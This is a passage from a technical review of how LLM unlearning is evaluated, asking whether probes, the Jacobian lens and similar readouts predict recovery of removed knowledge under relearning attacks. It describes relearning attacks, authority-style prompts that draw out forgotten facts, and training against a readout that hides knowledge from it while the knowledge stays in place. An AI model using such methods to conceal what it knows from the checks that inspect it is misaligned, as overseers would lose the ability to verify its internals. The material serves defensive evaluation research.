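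The 20 metrics did not include a trained linear probe, so the comparison cannot show whether patching finds more than a probe does. Patching did better than the logit lens, which fails when unlearning shifts the coordinates, but a probe can adapt to that shift because researchers fit a new one to each unlearned model. In the "historical fiction" example, a genre probe might have found the answer at layer 13, just as patching did. A probe would be simple to add, since the models are from TOFU and a retain-only model is available as a control.

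### Does a stable score predict recovery?

Lee and colleagues argue that the depth score's stability makes it "a strong predictor of robust knowledge erasure", so that developers could skip some of the tests they now run after relearning. But stability and prediction are different properties. The formula for stability under relearning is

1 − |change in unlearned model − change in retain-only model| / (|change in unlearned model| + |change in retain-only model|),

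with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Each change is in the metric itself. A metric that gave every model 0.5 would be perfectly stable and would predict nothing.

A metric can also be unstable because it correctly detects recovery. One pass of relearning restored the unlearned models' written answers, so the score for word overlap with the correct answers rose sharply and its stability was only 0.20. The depth score hardly moved even though the answers had returned. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that brief fine-tuning realigns the output without changing much of the underlying knowledge.

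The score could still predict recovery well if checkpoints with low scores before relearning recovered more than those with high scores. To test this, researchers have to measure the score first, relearn every checkpoint in the same way, and correlate the score with the excess recovery. Lee and colleagues do not report that correlation, but Song and colleagues compare depth scores with later recovery in a few checkpoints.

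## How well do internal measurements predict recovery?

No published study appears to have compared linear-probe accuracy with the amount of knowledge recovered across many unlearned language models. The evidence on prediction comes from other internal measurements, which rank checkpoints by recovery better than chance, but only weakly among checkpoints that already pass the usual output test. They barely predict which individual facts will return.

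Several studies come close to testing whether probe accuracy predicts recovery across unlearned models. Jang and colleagues used linear probes and recovery attempts on the same models, but probed only two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, too few for a correlation. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* covers more methods, but its probe was about equally accurate after all of them, so probe accuracy could not rank them. Plantinga and colleagues found decodable traces and faster relearning in the same speech models, but compared models with different language histories rather than checkpoints with different probe scores. The artificial-grammar experiments tracked both probe accuracy and relearning time, but along a single training run and without an unlearning method.

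Internal measurements could improve on predictions of recovery made from output scores alone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compared checkpoints unlearned with and without its proposed addition, matched to have almost identical accuracy on the forget set. After the same relearning, the checkpoints with the addition were consistently less accurate, a difference that accuracy before relearning could not have predicted.

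### The Jacobian lens

Song and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict recovery. Their measurement, J-Access, tests whether a forgotten answer is still easily accessible in the middle and later layers. It is computed by applying to the hidden states the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to find concepts that a model represents but has not yet put into words.

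A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry describes how much one number in a late hidden state changes when one number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. For a given layer, the lens uses

J = the average of (change in late hidden state / change in hidden state at this layer).

The average covers ordinary text and many token positions, and it includes effects on later tokens as well as on the same one. To read a hidden state h, the researcher multiplies it by J, applies the model's usual rescaling, and then applies the output layer:

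token scores = output layer(rescale(J·h)).

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the researcher can check how highly the forgotten answer ranks.

J is not trained to predict answers, so it can't learn the task the way a linear probe can. Because it is averaged over ordinary text, it should also leave out most of any suppression that only forget-set questions trigger. But the Jacobian lens is only an approximation, because it uses one table of averages for later layers that are not linear and process each prompt differently, so an answer can be present and still rank low.

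### From the lens to a score

J-Access turns these rankings into one number per checkpoint:

1. Write questions that point to a forgotten author without containing the answer. For each question, list the tokens that would express the answer. The main version uses the pieces of the author's name. A wider version adds content words from the answers, leaving out common words and words that a model could infer.
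2. Put the questions to the unlearned model, and keep only those where it produces none of the listed tokens.
3. Apply the lens at a range of middle-to-late layers and at several token positions. Count the answer as accessible if any listed token ranks in the top ten at any of them.
4. Calculate the share of accessible answers, A. Do the same for the original and retain-only models on the same questions.
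5. Scale the result:

(A for unlearned − A for retain-only) / (A for original − A for retain-only).

For example, if the shares are 50% for the unlearned model, 60% for the original and 20% for the retain-only model, J-Access is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.75. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's share equals the retain-only model's, and 1 means it equals the original's. Scores can fall outside this range.

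Step 2 restricts the measurement to knowledge that the model doesn't express, since ordinary tests would already detect the rest. Each checkpoint therefore gets its own selection of questions. A weakly unlearned checkpoint is scored only on the few questions it fails, which may be unusual. Scoring the reference models on the same selection corrects for some of this. The retain-only model is also needed because the lens has so many chances to find a listed token that some hits will occur by chance.

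### The audit of 398 checkpoints

Song and colleagues applied J-Access to all 398 unlearned TOFU models that the *OpenUnlearning* project released. The models cover eight methods, each with many training settings, and all use the largest forget set, which has 20 authors. In the table, AltPO trains a model to prefer alternative answers, IdkNLL trains it directly on "I don't know" responses, and UNDIAL trains it on adjusted versions of its own predictions. The third column corrects for testing so many models at once.

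| Method | Above the retain-only level | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| All | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

The typical checkpoint had moved less than a third of the way from the original model to the retain-only one. Checkpoints with similar output scores varied widely, even within a method, so testing one checkpoint per method could be misleading.

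RMU's median is 0.88, whereas linear probes on its WMDP models performed near chance. The lens may detect something those probes missed, but the comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ and some of the RMU settings in the TOFU collection may have changed the model very little.

Several checks suggest that J-Access measures knowledge of the forgotten authors. The signal for these authors was stronger than for matched decoys, and it disappeared for comparable authors the models had never seen. Recalculating the lens on the unlearned models hardly changed the results. J-Access also had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses activation patching instead of a lens and rises as knowledge is removed more deeply.

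### Does J-Access predict recovery?

To test whether J-Access predicts recovery, Song and colleagues measured it first, then ran their relearning test on a subset of the checkpoints. They chose the subset to cover different methods and levels of forgetting, but do not report its size in the main text. They measured recovery as excess revival (the share of answers revived beyond what a retain-only model gains) and as steps to recovery.

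The next table gives their rank correlations. The last column converts each one into the chance that, of two checkpoints picked at random, the one with higher J-Access recovers more (or, for steps, recovers sooner). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The conversion assumes both quantities are normally distributed, so it is only a guide.

| What J-Access was compared with | Correlation | Higher score recovers more or sooner |
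|---|---|---|
| Excess revival, all relearned checkpoints | +0.35 | 62% |
| Excess revival, controlling for output scores | +0.33 | 61% |
| Excess revival, within each method | +0.45 | 65% |
| Excess revival, within each method, wider token set | +0.71 | 76% |
| Excess revival, checkpoints that pass the output test | +0.18 | 56% |
| Steps to recovery, all relearned checkpoints | −0.70 | 75% |

The precision of these figures is hard to judge without the number of checkpoints. A correlation of 0.35 is statistically significant at the 5% level with about 32 checkpoints, but a correlation of 0.18 needs about 119. With 50 checkpoints, the 95% interval around 0.35 would run from 0.08 to 0.57. Better evidence that the relationship is real is that the correlation was positive in all eight separate methods, which would happen only once in 256 times if each sign were a coin toss.

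The output scores in the second row are TOFU's two metrics, Forget Quality and Model Utility. Forget Quality tests whether a model's answers about the forgotten authors are statistically distinguishable from those of a retain-only model, and Model Utility measures the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Controlling for these scores barely changed the correlation, so J-Access was not simply identifying checkpoints that they already showed were weakly unlearned.

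But Song and colleagues did not control for the probability that a checkpoint assigned to the right answers before relearning, or report how well it alone ranked the checkpoints. This matters most for steps to recovery, which depends on when that probability crosses a threshold. A checkpoint that starts closer to the threshold will usually reach it sooner. Some of the −0.70 could therefore reflect the starting point, which a developer can measure without looking inside the model.

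The correlation was stronger within methods than across them, perhaps because the same J-Access score means something different after RMU than after refusal training. It was stronger still with the wider token set. The relearning test measures recall of facts about the authors, and the wider set includes words from those facts as well as names. However, the main analysis used the name-based set, and the +0.71 comes from a variant without the control for output scores. That result would be more convincing if it held on a new set of checkpoints.

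The row for checkpoints that pass the output test (Forget Quality above 0.01) matters most to a developer, because nobody would release a checkpoint that fails it. Among checkpoints that pass, J-Access identifies the one that recovers more only 56% of the time.

This figure could be low even if J-Access works the same way on good checkpoints. Checkpoints that pass are probably more alike, and a correlation shrinks when there is less variation. If they varied half as much in J-Access as the full group did, a correlation of 0.35 would fall to 0.18 with no change in the underlying relationship. J-Access could still be used to identify an unusually risky checkpoint, but it would be unreliable for choosing between two similar ones.

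### Deep and shallow unlearning

Song and colleagues also compared groups of models with the highest and lowest Unlearning Depth Scores. The last column gives the share of answers that relearning restored.

| Models | Unlearning Depth Score | J-Access | Model Utility | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.05 | – | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
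| IdkDPO | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 2.0% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 0.59 | – | 69.5% |

The gap between deep and shallow unlearning is very large even within a single method, so the training settings mattered more here than the choice between RMU and gradient difference. General damage can't explain the result for gradient difference, because the deep models kept more of their other knowledge than the shallow ones. It could explain the result for RMU, because a broken model would also get a high depth score and recover none of the removed knowledge, and the comparison includes no utility score for the RMU models.

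The deep gradient-difference models come close to being the first example of unlearned language models in which the answers are both undetectable internally and hard to restore. But nobody has fitted a linear probe to them, and a different relearning test might restore more of the answers.

These results don't establish how well the depth score predicts recovery in general. Choosing extreme groups makes almost any relationship look strong, and no model in the table has a depth score between 0.34 and 0.81. The three models with scores above 0.8 differ in recovery by only 2.5 points, too little to show whether the score can rank them. J-Access separates the same groups equally well, but its correlation with recovery was only moderate over a wider range of checkpoints.

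### Change in the weights' influence

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried to predict recovery without looking for an answer at all. Their measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, is based on Fisher information. They calculate it for each weight on a given set of texts, which gives a very long list of numbers, F, and then measure how far unlearning has changed the list:

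CoFi shift = ‖F before − F after‖ / ‖F before‖ × 100%.

They calculate the shift on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. A precise method would produce a large shift on the forget set and small shifts on the other two. If every shift is below 1.5%, they call the update a no-op, meaning it did almost nothing. They call the update globally destructive if the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts.

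The general-text shift is meant to separate resistance from damage. A checkpoint may recover little because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer works. A large shift on general text suggests damage.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested whether internal measurements predict recovery in 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned with a different method on WMDP. They fine-tuned each version on 50 forget-set documents for five passes and measured the gain in accuracy. The CoFi shift on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain (p = 0.030). With only 11 versions, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

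The table shows the shifts alongside the accuracies before and after relearning. WMDP accuracy is the average for biology and cybersecurity, and general accuracy is measured on MMLU subjects unrelated to either.

| Method | CoFi shift, forget set | CoFi shift, general text | General accuracy | WMDP before relearning | WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 65.7% | 57.0% | – |
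| RSV | 0.03% | 0.23% | 65.7% | 57.3% | 57.1% |
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.21% | 65.7% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.93% | 65.9% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 0.22% | 64.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 1.85% | 62.9% | 40.3% | 56.2% |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 2.20% | 60.8% | 38.8% | 56.1% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 0.24% | 64.7% | 29.4% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 0.50% | 61.4% | 26.3% | 56.5% |
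| Gradient difference | 2.81% | 11.40% | 24.0% | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 15.26% | 26.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 12.20% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 24.6% |

Every model that still worked returned to about 57%, the original model's accuracy, so the gain depended almost entirely on how much accuracy the model had lost. Adaptive RMU gained the most because it had lost the most. RSV, ATU and Obliviate had no lost accuracy to regain.

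Among the eight models that were not badly damaged in Ataee and Triantafillou's own results, those with lower WMDP accuracy before relearning always gained more. The CoFi shift had a rank correlation of 0.68 in the same group (p = 0.062). This is evidence against their argument that the CoFi shift contains information about later recovery that accuracy at one moment does not. The three damaged models are also easy to identify without CoFi, since they answer general questions at about the level of guessing.

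No model in the table both still worked and resisted relearning, so the experiment could not test whether CoFi can detect real resistance. Results on other models also weaken the separation. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent counted as globally destructive and left general accuracy near chance, but the model regained 16.5 points of WMDP accuracy. On Qwen3-32B, Adaptive RMU counted as a no-op even though it had reduced WMDP accuracy, and relearning restored 6 points.

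This case also shows why studies of linear probes should report how much knowledge each checkpoint lost. Including checkpoints that barely changed can create a correlation between a measurement and recovery, even if the measurement doesn't distinguish durable from temporary removal.

### Can a readout tell which facts will return?

A person who asks a company to delete a fact wants to know about that fact, not the checkpoint's average. Using the same relearning runs, Song and colleagues scored every suppressed answer within each checkpoint by the best rank its tokens reached under the lens, then checked whether the answers that later revived had scored higher than the rest. They compared J-Access with the answer's probability before relearning, the logit lens, and membership-inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data.

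| Measurement before relearning | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six membership-inference attacks | 0.579 |
| J-Access, wider token set | 0.555 |
| Logit lens | 0.548 |
| J-Access, preregistered version | 0.504 |

None of these predicts recovery much better than chance. J-Access did no better than the answer's probability, which requires no lens. Adding J-Access to a model that already used the output measurements and membership-inference attacks raised the AUROC by only 0.0002.

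Song and colleagues explain the contrast by proposing that many facts share a retrieval route, which unlearning mostly blocks while leaving the facts themselves in place. On this view, J-Access measures how badly the route is blocked, which is a property of the whole checkpoint. Fine-tuning on a few authors reopens the route for the other authors, and the details of the fine-tuning determine which answers cross the threshold for revival. This fits the finding by Hong and colleagues that unlearning hardly changed the parts of the network thought to store facts.

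Noise could also explain why the scores predict recovery better for checkpoints than for individual answers. A checkpoint's score averages over many questions, so errors on individual questions largely cancel. A single answer's score is noisier, and so is its outcome, because a small change in wording can change whether the answer counts as revived. The near-chance AUROCs therefore don't prove that individual facts leave no trace.

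### Facts that a model half knows

Outside unlearning, some traces of knowledge do predict which facts a model will learn. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identification codes of medical and biological terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code, even if its usual answer was wrong.

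They then fine-tuned the model on 800 codes from a catalogue of human disease features, for 20 passes. The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a code with latent knowledge and 11.4 passes to learn one without. After adjusting for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature and in curated records, they estimated a hazard ratio of 2.7 (95% confidence interval 2.0–3.7). At a typical point in training, the model was therefore 2.7 times as likely to learn a given code next if it had shown latent knowledge of that code.

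Another part of the study is closer to a recovery test, because it trained the model on some facts and tested it on others. After fine-tuning on 400 codes from a catalogue of gene functions, the model at some point gave the right answer for 22 of 379 other codes that it had previously got wrong. Latent knowledge was again the strongest predictor, with a hazard ratio of 13.7, but the confidence interval is very wide (4.4–42.6) because the model got so few of these codes right.

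Some of these 22 codes may have appeared through ordinary fluctuation. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi checked the answers after each of 20 passes and counted a code if it was correct even once. If a model already gives the right code in a few samples out of 50, a small change can make that code its top answer. The model also got 24 of the 43 codes it knew at the start wrong at least once. Even so, the result shows that the facts a model gains without being taught them are not a random selection.

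Their measurement comes from sampled answers rather than hidden states, so the nearest equivalent in the unlearning experiment is the probability of the correct answer. This probability was also the best predictor there, but it was much weaker, at 0.58.

### Entangled facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to predict which prompts would bring back forgotten facts from how closely those facts are connected to others. They drew a network of the people, places and things in the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear in the same chapters, and built another from Wikipedia articles on US senators. Each prompt gets an entanglement score, which is the sum over every entity it names of

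(times named) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central figure).

A prompt that names one central figure and one entity two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. The score depends only on the prompt and the network, so researchers can calculate it before unlearning.

Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts produced more correct answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After fine-tuning on rewritten text, the method behind the Harry Potter model, the correlations were still positive but weaker (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty to protect other outputs, they became negative in every model and on both subjects (−0.14 to −0.25). They suggest that entangled facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

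Changing the prompts gave the same pattern. When the researchers named more entities in low-scoring prompts, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after training on rewritten text, but fell from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Naming more entities can also give the model hints, so the rise may not be due to entanglement alone, though the fall is harder to explain by hints.

The pattern was different between prompt styles. Prompts that appealed to authority, such as one from a supposed records official, had the highest average entanglement. After gradient ascent, these prompts drew correct answers 5 to 17 percentage points more often than direct questions did, in all four models and on both subjects, although the negative correlations would suggest fewer. Prompt style evidently affected the answers in ways that the entanglement score does not capture.

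Shah and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a response would be factually correct. The best reached an AUROC of 0.834 on new prompts, far above the results for single facts in TOFU. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 28,800 responses came from both original and unlearned models, and the classifier's inputs included which kind of model produced each response, along with the model's size, the subject and the style of the prompt. The classifier could score well partly by predicting correct answers more often for original models than for unlearned ones. Song and colleagues' figures compare answers within a single checkpoint, where none of that information helps.

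Both studies used facts from pretraining, which vary widely in how often they appear in the training text. TOFU's models learned every invented fact from the same fine-tuning data, over the same number of passes, so there may be little difference between facts for a readout to detect. The result for single facts therefore might not carry over to real people or hazardous biology.

Researchers could test the shared-route explanation by relearning the same checkpoint several times, with different authors in the fine-tuning data each time. If the same held-out answers returned in every run, something specific to those facts must have survived unlearning, and the current readouts are missing it. If different answers returned each time, no measurement of the checkpoint alone could have predicted which ones.

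## Does the prediction survive when a model is trained against the readout?

J-Access predicts recovery to some extent, so a developer may want to train a model to lower it. The correlation doesn't show that this would reduce recovery, because it comes from checkpoints that had not been trained to lower the score. When Song and colleagues tried it, the score fell but recovery increased. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained against decoders that they kept refitting, and recovery fell on one benchmark but not on another.

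### Why the link can break

Unlearning that prevents a stored fact from reaching the model's output can lower both a readout's score and later recovery of the fact, which would explain why the two are correlated. Training against the readout penalizes only the score, so it makes whatever change lowers the score most easily. That change may leave the knowledge intact.

A model trained against a linear probe may still encode the answer where the probe can't detect it. A four-letter probe computes four weighted sums, and softmax ignores any shift common to all four, so the prediction depends on at most three directions in the hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has at least 4,093 other directions. If the model also encodes the answer along one of those, training can remove it from the probe's three directions and leave a copy that later layers can use. The probe's accuracy then falls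 to chance, but fine-tuning may restore the answer as easily as before.

The answer depends on whether the developer freezes the readout or refits it as the model changes. Training can defeat a frozen readout by making it confidently wrong, for example by swapping the patterns that represent A and B. The readout's loss can then rise without limit, even though a new probe would decode the swapped patterns well.

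Refitting the decoder prevents this. A text decoder with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 the best decoder's average loss is never above ln 32,000, or about 10.4. Training can raise the best decoder's loss towards that limit only by removing information that decoders of this kind can use.

In practice, a readout can fail to keep up with a model trained against it, even if the readout is refitted throughout training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while training a second classifier to predict the writer's race, using dialect as a proxy. They also trained the network to make this classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy dropped to 49.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

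Elazar and Goldberg then fitted a new classifier of the same design to the finished network, and it reached 56.0% accuracy. With 10,000 test tweets, that is about twelve standard errors above chance. Training against five classifiers at once reduced the figure only to 54.8%. They concluded that nobody should trust the score of the classifier used in training without a separate check.

### Penalising J-Access

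Song and colleagues added a penalty on J-Access, which measures how often the Jacobian lens still finds answers that the model no longer gives. They used penalty weights of 0, 5 and 10, with three random seeds each, and then ran their usual relearning test.

| Penalty weight | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Model Utility | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
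| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |

Across ordinary checkpoints, lower J-Access went with less recovery, but when a model was trained against the readout, it went with more. The Unlearning Depth Score, which rises as unlearning removes an answer more deeply, barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the penalty suppressed the evidence the lens detects but left the knowledge in place.

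This result comes from nine models, and the main text gives one figure per weight. If the penalty had no effect on recovery, the three figures would still be in rising order one time in six. Results from the individual runs could be stronger evidence. For example, if each of the three models at weight 10 revived more answers than any of the three at weight 0, the probability of that by chance would be one in 20.

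The penalty also only slightly lowered J-Access, the score it targeted. J-Access stayed far above the 0.05 to 0.15 of the models that resisted relearning, and doubling the weight from 5 to 10 lowered it by only 0.02. Utility fell as well, so the penalty may have disturbed the model in ways unrelated to hiding answers. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about modest reductions in J-Access, but a penalty strong enough to bring the score near zero might have a different effect.

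The depth score didn't reflect the extra recovery either. Lee and colleagues suggest counting a model as erased if it scores above 0.77. The models at weight 5 passed with 0.78, yet they recovered more than a third of their answers. The refusal-style models scored 0.81 and had recovered only 2% of theirs.

### A frozen probe that seemed to help

Freezing the readout does not always backfire. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, describe a method called PRISM that trains against a frozen probe. They first fit the probe at one layer to tell text the model should forget from harmless text. They also train it on hidden states shifted by

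ε · sign(gradient of the probe's loss),

a small step in the direction that confuses the probe most. This makes the probe harder to fool with slight changes. They then freeze it and unlearn with NPO plus a penalty,

−log(probability that the probe gives to "harmless"),

on the hidden states of forget-set text. PRISM also makes the unlearning loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with retained knowledge.

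Yan and colleagues ran PRISM with and without the probe on passages from the Harry Potter books to see what the probe contributed. Both versions scored zero on the forget set before relearning. After 100 relearning steps, verbatim recall was 6.8 with the probe and 11.1 without it, and knowledge recall was 33.0 with it and 41.0 without it. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the lower recovery, since the version with the probe scored higher on the retain set before relearning (49.6 against 36.5). Removing the probe also increased recovery in a variant that lacked the step for handling conflicting updates.

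However, this probe identifies a kind of text rather than the answer to a question. Training against it may make the model treat Harry Potter passages as ordinary text without making any particular fact harder to decode. The result therefore shows that penalising a frozen readout can coincide with less recovery, but it provides little evidence about the effect of penalising the decodability of answers.

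### Refitting the decoders during unlearning

Reisizadeh and colleagues call their method Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression, or PARS. It attaches a trained text decoder to each of several layers. Let θ be the model's weights, φ the decoders' weights, and P(θ, φ) the decoders' total loss when they predict forget-set text from the hidden states. For the current model, the best decoders are

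φ*(θ) = the φ that minimises P(θ, φ).

PARS then changes the model to minimise

F(θ) + α · R(θ) − (β/k) · P(θ, φ*(θ)),

where F is the NPO loss on the forget set, R is the ordinary loss on the retain set and k is the number of layers with a decoder. The constants α and β set how much weight goes to retained knowledge and to defeating the decoders. The minus sign is what makes this a contest: the decoders train to lower P, and the model trains to raise it.

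The experiments used four layers in the upper half of each network. PARS took about two hours longer to train than NPO alone and used 15–50% more memory.

Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set from MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. The table gives recall before and after this retraining. In the table, SAM means NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the unlearning.

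| Method | Verbatim recall before | Verbatim recall after | Knowledge recall before | Knowledge recall after | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 55.2 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 42.0 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

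PARS ended with the lowest verbatim recall and knowledge recall, at about the same level of retained knowledge. The paper's text gives reductions relative to SAM of 61% for verbatim recall and 19% for knowledge recall, but the figures in its table work out to 35% and 10%. The verbatim reduction is still substantial, but the 4.8-point gap in knowledge recall could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 questions.

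The TOFU results are less favourable, because the advantage of training against the decoders disappeared after relearning. Before relearning, 13.0% of the PARS model's answers and 18.6% of the NPO model's implied the correct one. Afterwards, both figures were 20.4%, a rise of 7.4 points for PARS and 1.8 for NPO.

Some of the apparent recovery must be new learning. On MUSE-News, the gradient-difference and SimNPO models reproduced the articles better after relearning than the original model had. On TOFU, the gradient-difference model also scored higher than the original, at 31.9% against 26.7%. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not apply the same relearning to a model trained only on the retain data, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from new learning. The PARS model may hold less of the forgotten material, or it may learn this kind of text more slowly.

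Two other measurements suggest that PARS does not make a model resemble one that was never trained on the data. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each question on MUSE-News and kept the best, recall was still 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original model. On TOFU, a membership-inference score based on the least likely 40% of tokens was −104.6 for PARS, while the original model and the other methods all scored between −1.8 and −6.3. PARS seems to have made the forgotten text far less probable than it would be under a model that was never trained on it.

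Besides refitting, PARS and the J-Access penalty differ in benchmarks, penalty strength and relearning data, and PARS uses trained decoders where the J-Access penalty uses an averaged Jacobian. Their opposite results therefore can't establish that refitting caused the difference.

### Fresh readouts of another kind

The most direct check for hidden knowledge is to finish training, freeze the model and fit readouts that played no part in the training. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit new decoders to the PARS models. For a question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party, the new decoder at layer 28 produced "2 Silicon Valley techies", whereas the decoder for the NPO model had given the correct year. Fitting new decoders addresses the problem that Elazar and Goldberg found, in which the training classifier failed only because it had not kept up with changes in the model. But the new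 decoders would miss the same things as the ones PARS trained against, because they have the same form and layer 28 was one of its target layers.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* went further, with a method that trains against a linear probe. The probe separates memorised passages from similar passages that the model has not memorised. At each layer, training penalises

(w · (h for memorised text − h for control text))²,

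where w is the probe's direction, refitted every 25 steps on Pythia-70M. The hidden states come from the last token only. The method reduced the log-probability of memorised text by 3.25 per token, so a typical token became about 26 times less likely.

A new probe that also read the last token then got every passage wrong at the final layer. The paper interprets this to mean that training had reversed the signal instead of removing it, and that flipping the probe's predictions would give 100% accuracy. It recommends reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

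However, the paper's test method could produce the same score even if no signal were left. The paper used seven pairs of passages, training each probe on six and testing it on the seventh. Let d₁ to d₇ be the differences between the two passages in each pair, and suppose training has made them add up to zero. The average of the first six is then −d₇/6, which points in the opposite direction to d₇. A probe based on the average difference would therefore fail on every pair, and flipping its predictions would not make it work on passages outside the seven pairs. Testing on memorised passages that were not used in training would settle which explanation is right.

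A probe that averaged the hidden states over all tokens gives better evidence that some signal had survived. Its accuracy in the middle layers was 91–96%. With only seven pairs, though, the best layer of a useless probe would exceed 92.9% one time in 20, so the evidence is suggestive at most. Training the model against the averaged states instead of the last token's state lowered this probe's accuracy to 55–57% in those layers, but accuracy returned to 92.9% at the last layer.

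Work on removing concepts such as gender from hidden states shows why testing one alternative readout is not enough. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removed gender well enough that one type of nonlinear classifier could not recover it, but other types still could. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a case where small neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, reached about 80% on the same data. After the number of dimensions was reduced, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there from the start, but the neural networks had failed because the data were hard to learn from.

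### Then relearning

Even many readouts together can miss knowledge that remains in the weights, as happened with RMU, so a relearning test has to follow. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* ran relearning tests on other edits but not on the models it had trained against a probe. PARS has relearning results but no results from newly trained readouts of a different kind.

A study that did both could unlearn copies of one model in four ways: with no readout penalty, with a penalty on a frozen readout, with a penalty on a refitted readout, and with an equally strong penalty on a probe for random labels. The random-label version would show how much of any effect comes from disturbing the hidden states in general. The researcher would compare checkpoints with similar forget-set accuracy and general ability, fit readouts that none of the training had used, and then fine-tune every checkpoint and a retain-only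 model in the same way.

If the penalised readout scored low but a fresh one scored high and the answers returned, the penalty would have moved the information to where the first readout could not detect it. If every readout scored low and the answers still returned, the knowledge would either be in the weights without showing in the activations, or be in a form that all the readouts missed. Real removal would require both low scores on the fresh readouts and less excess recovery than in the random-label version.
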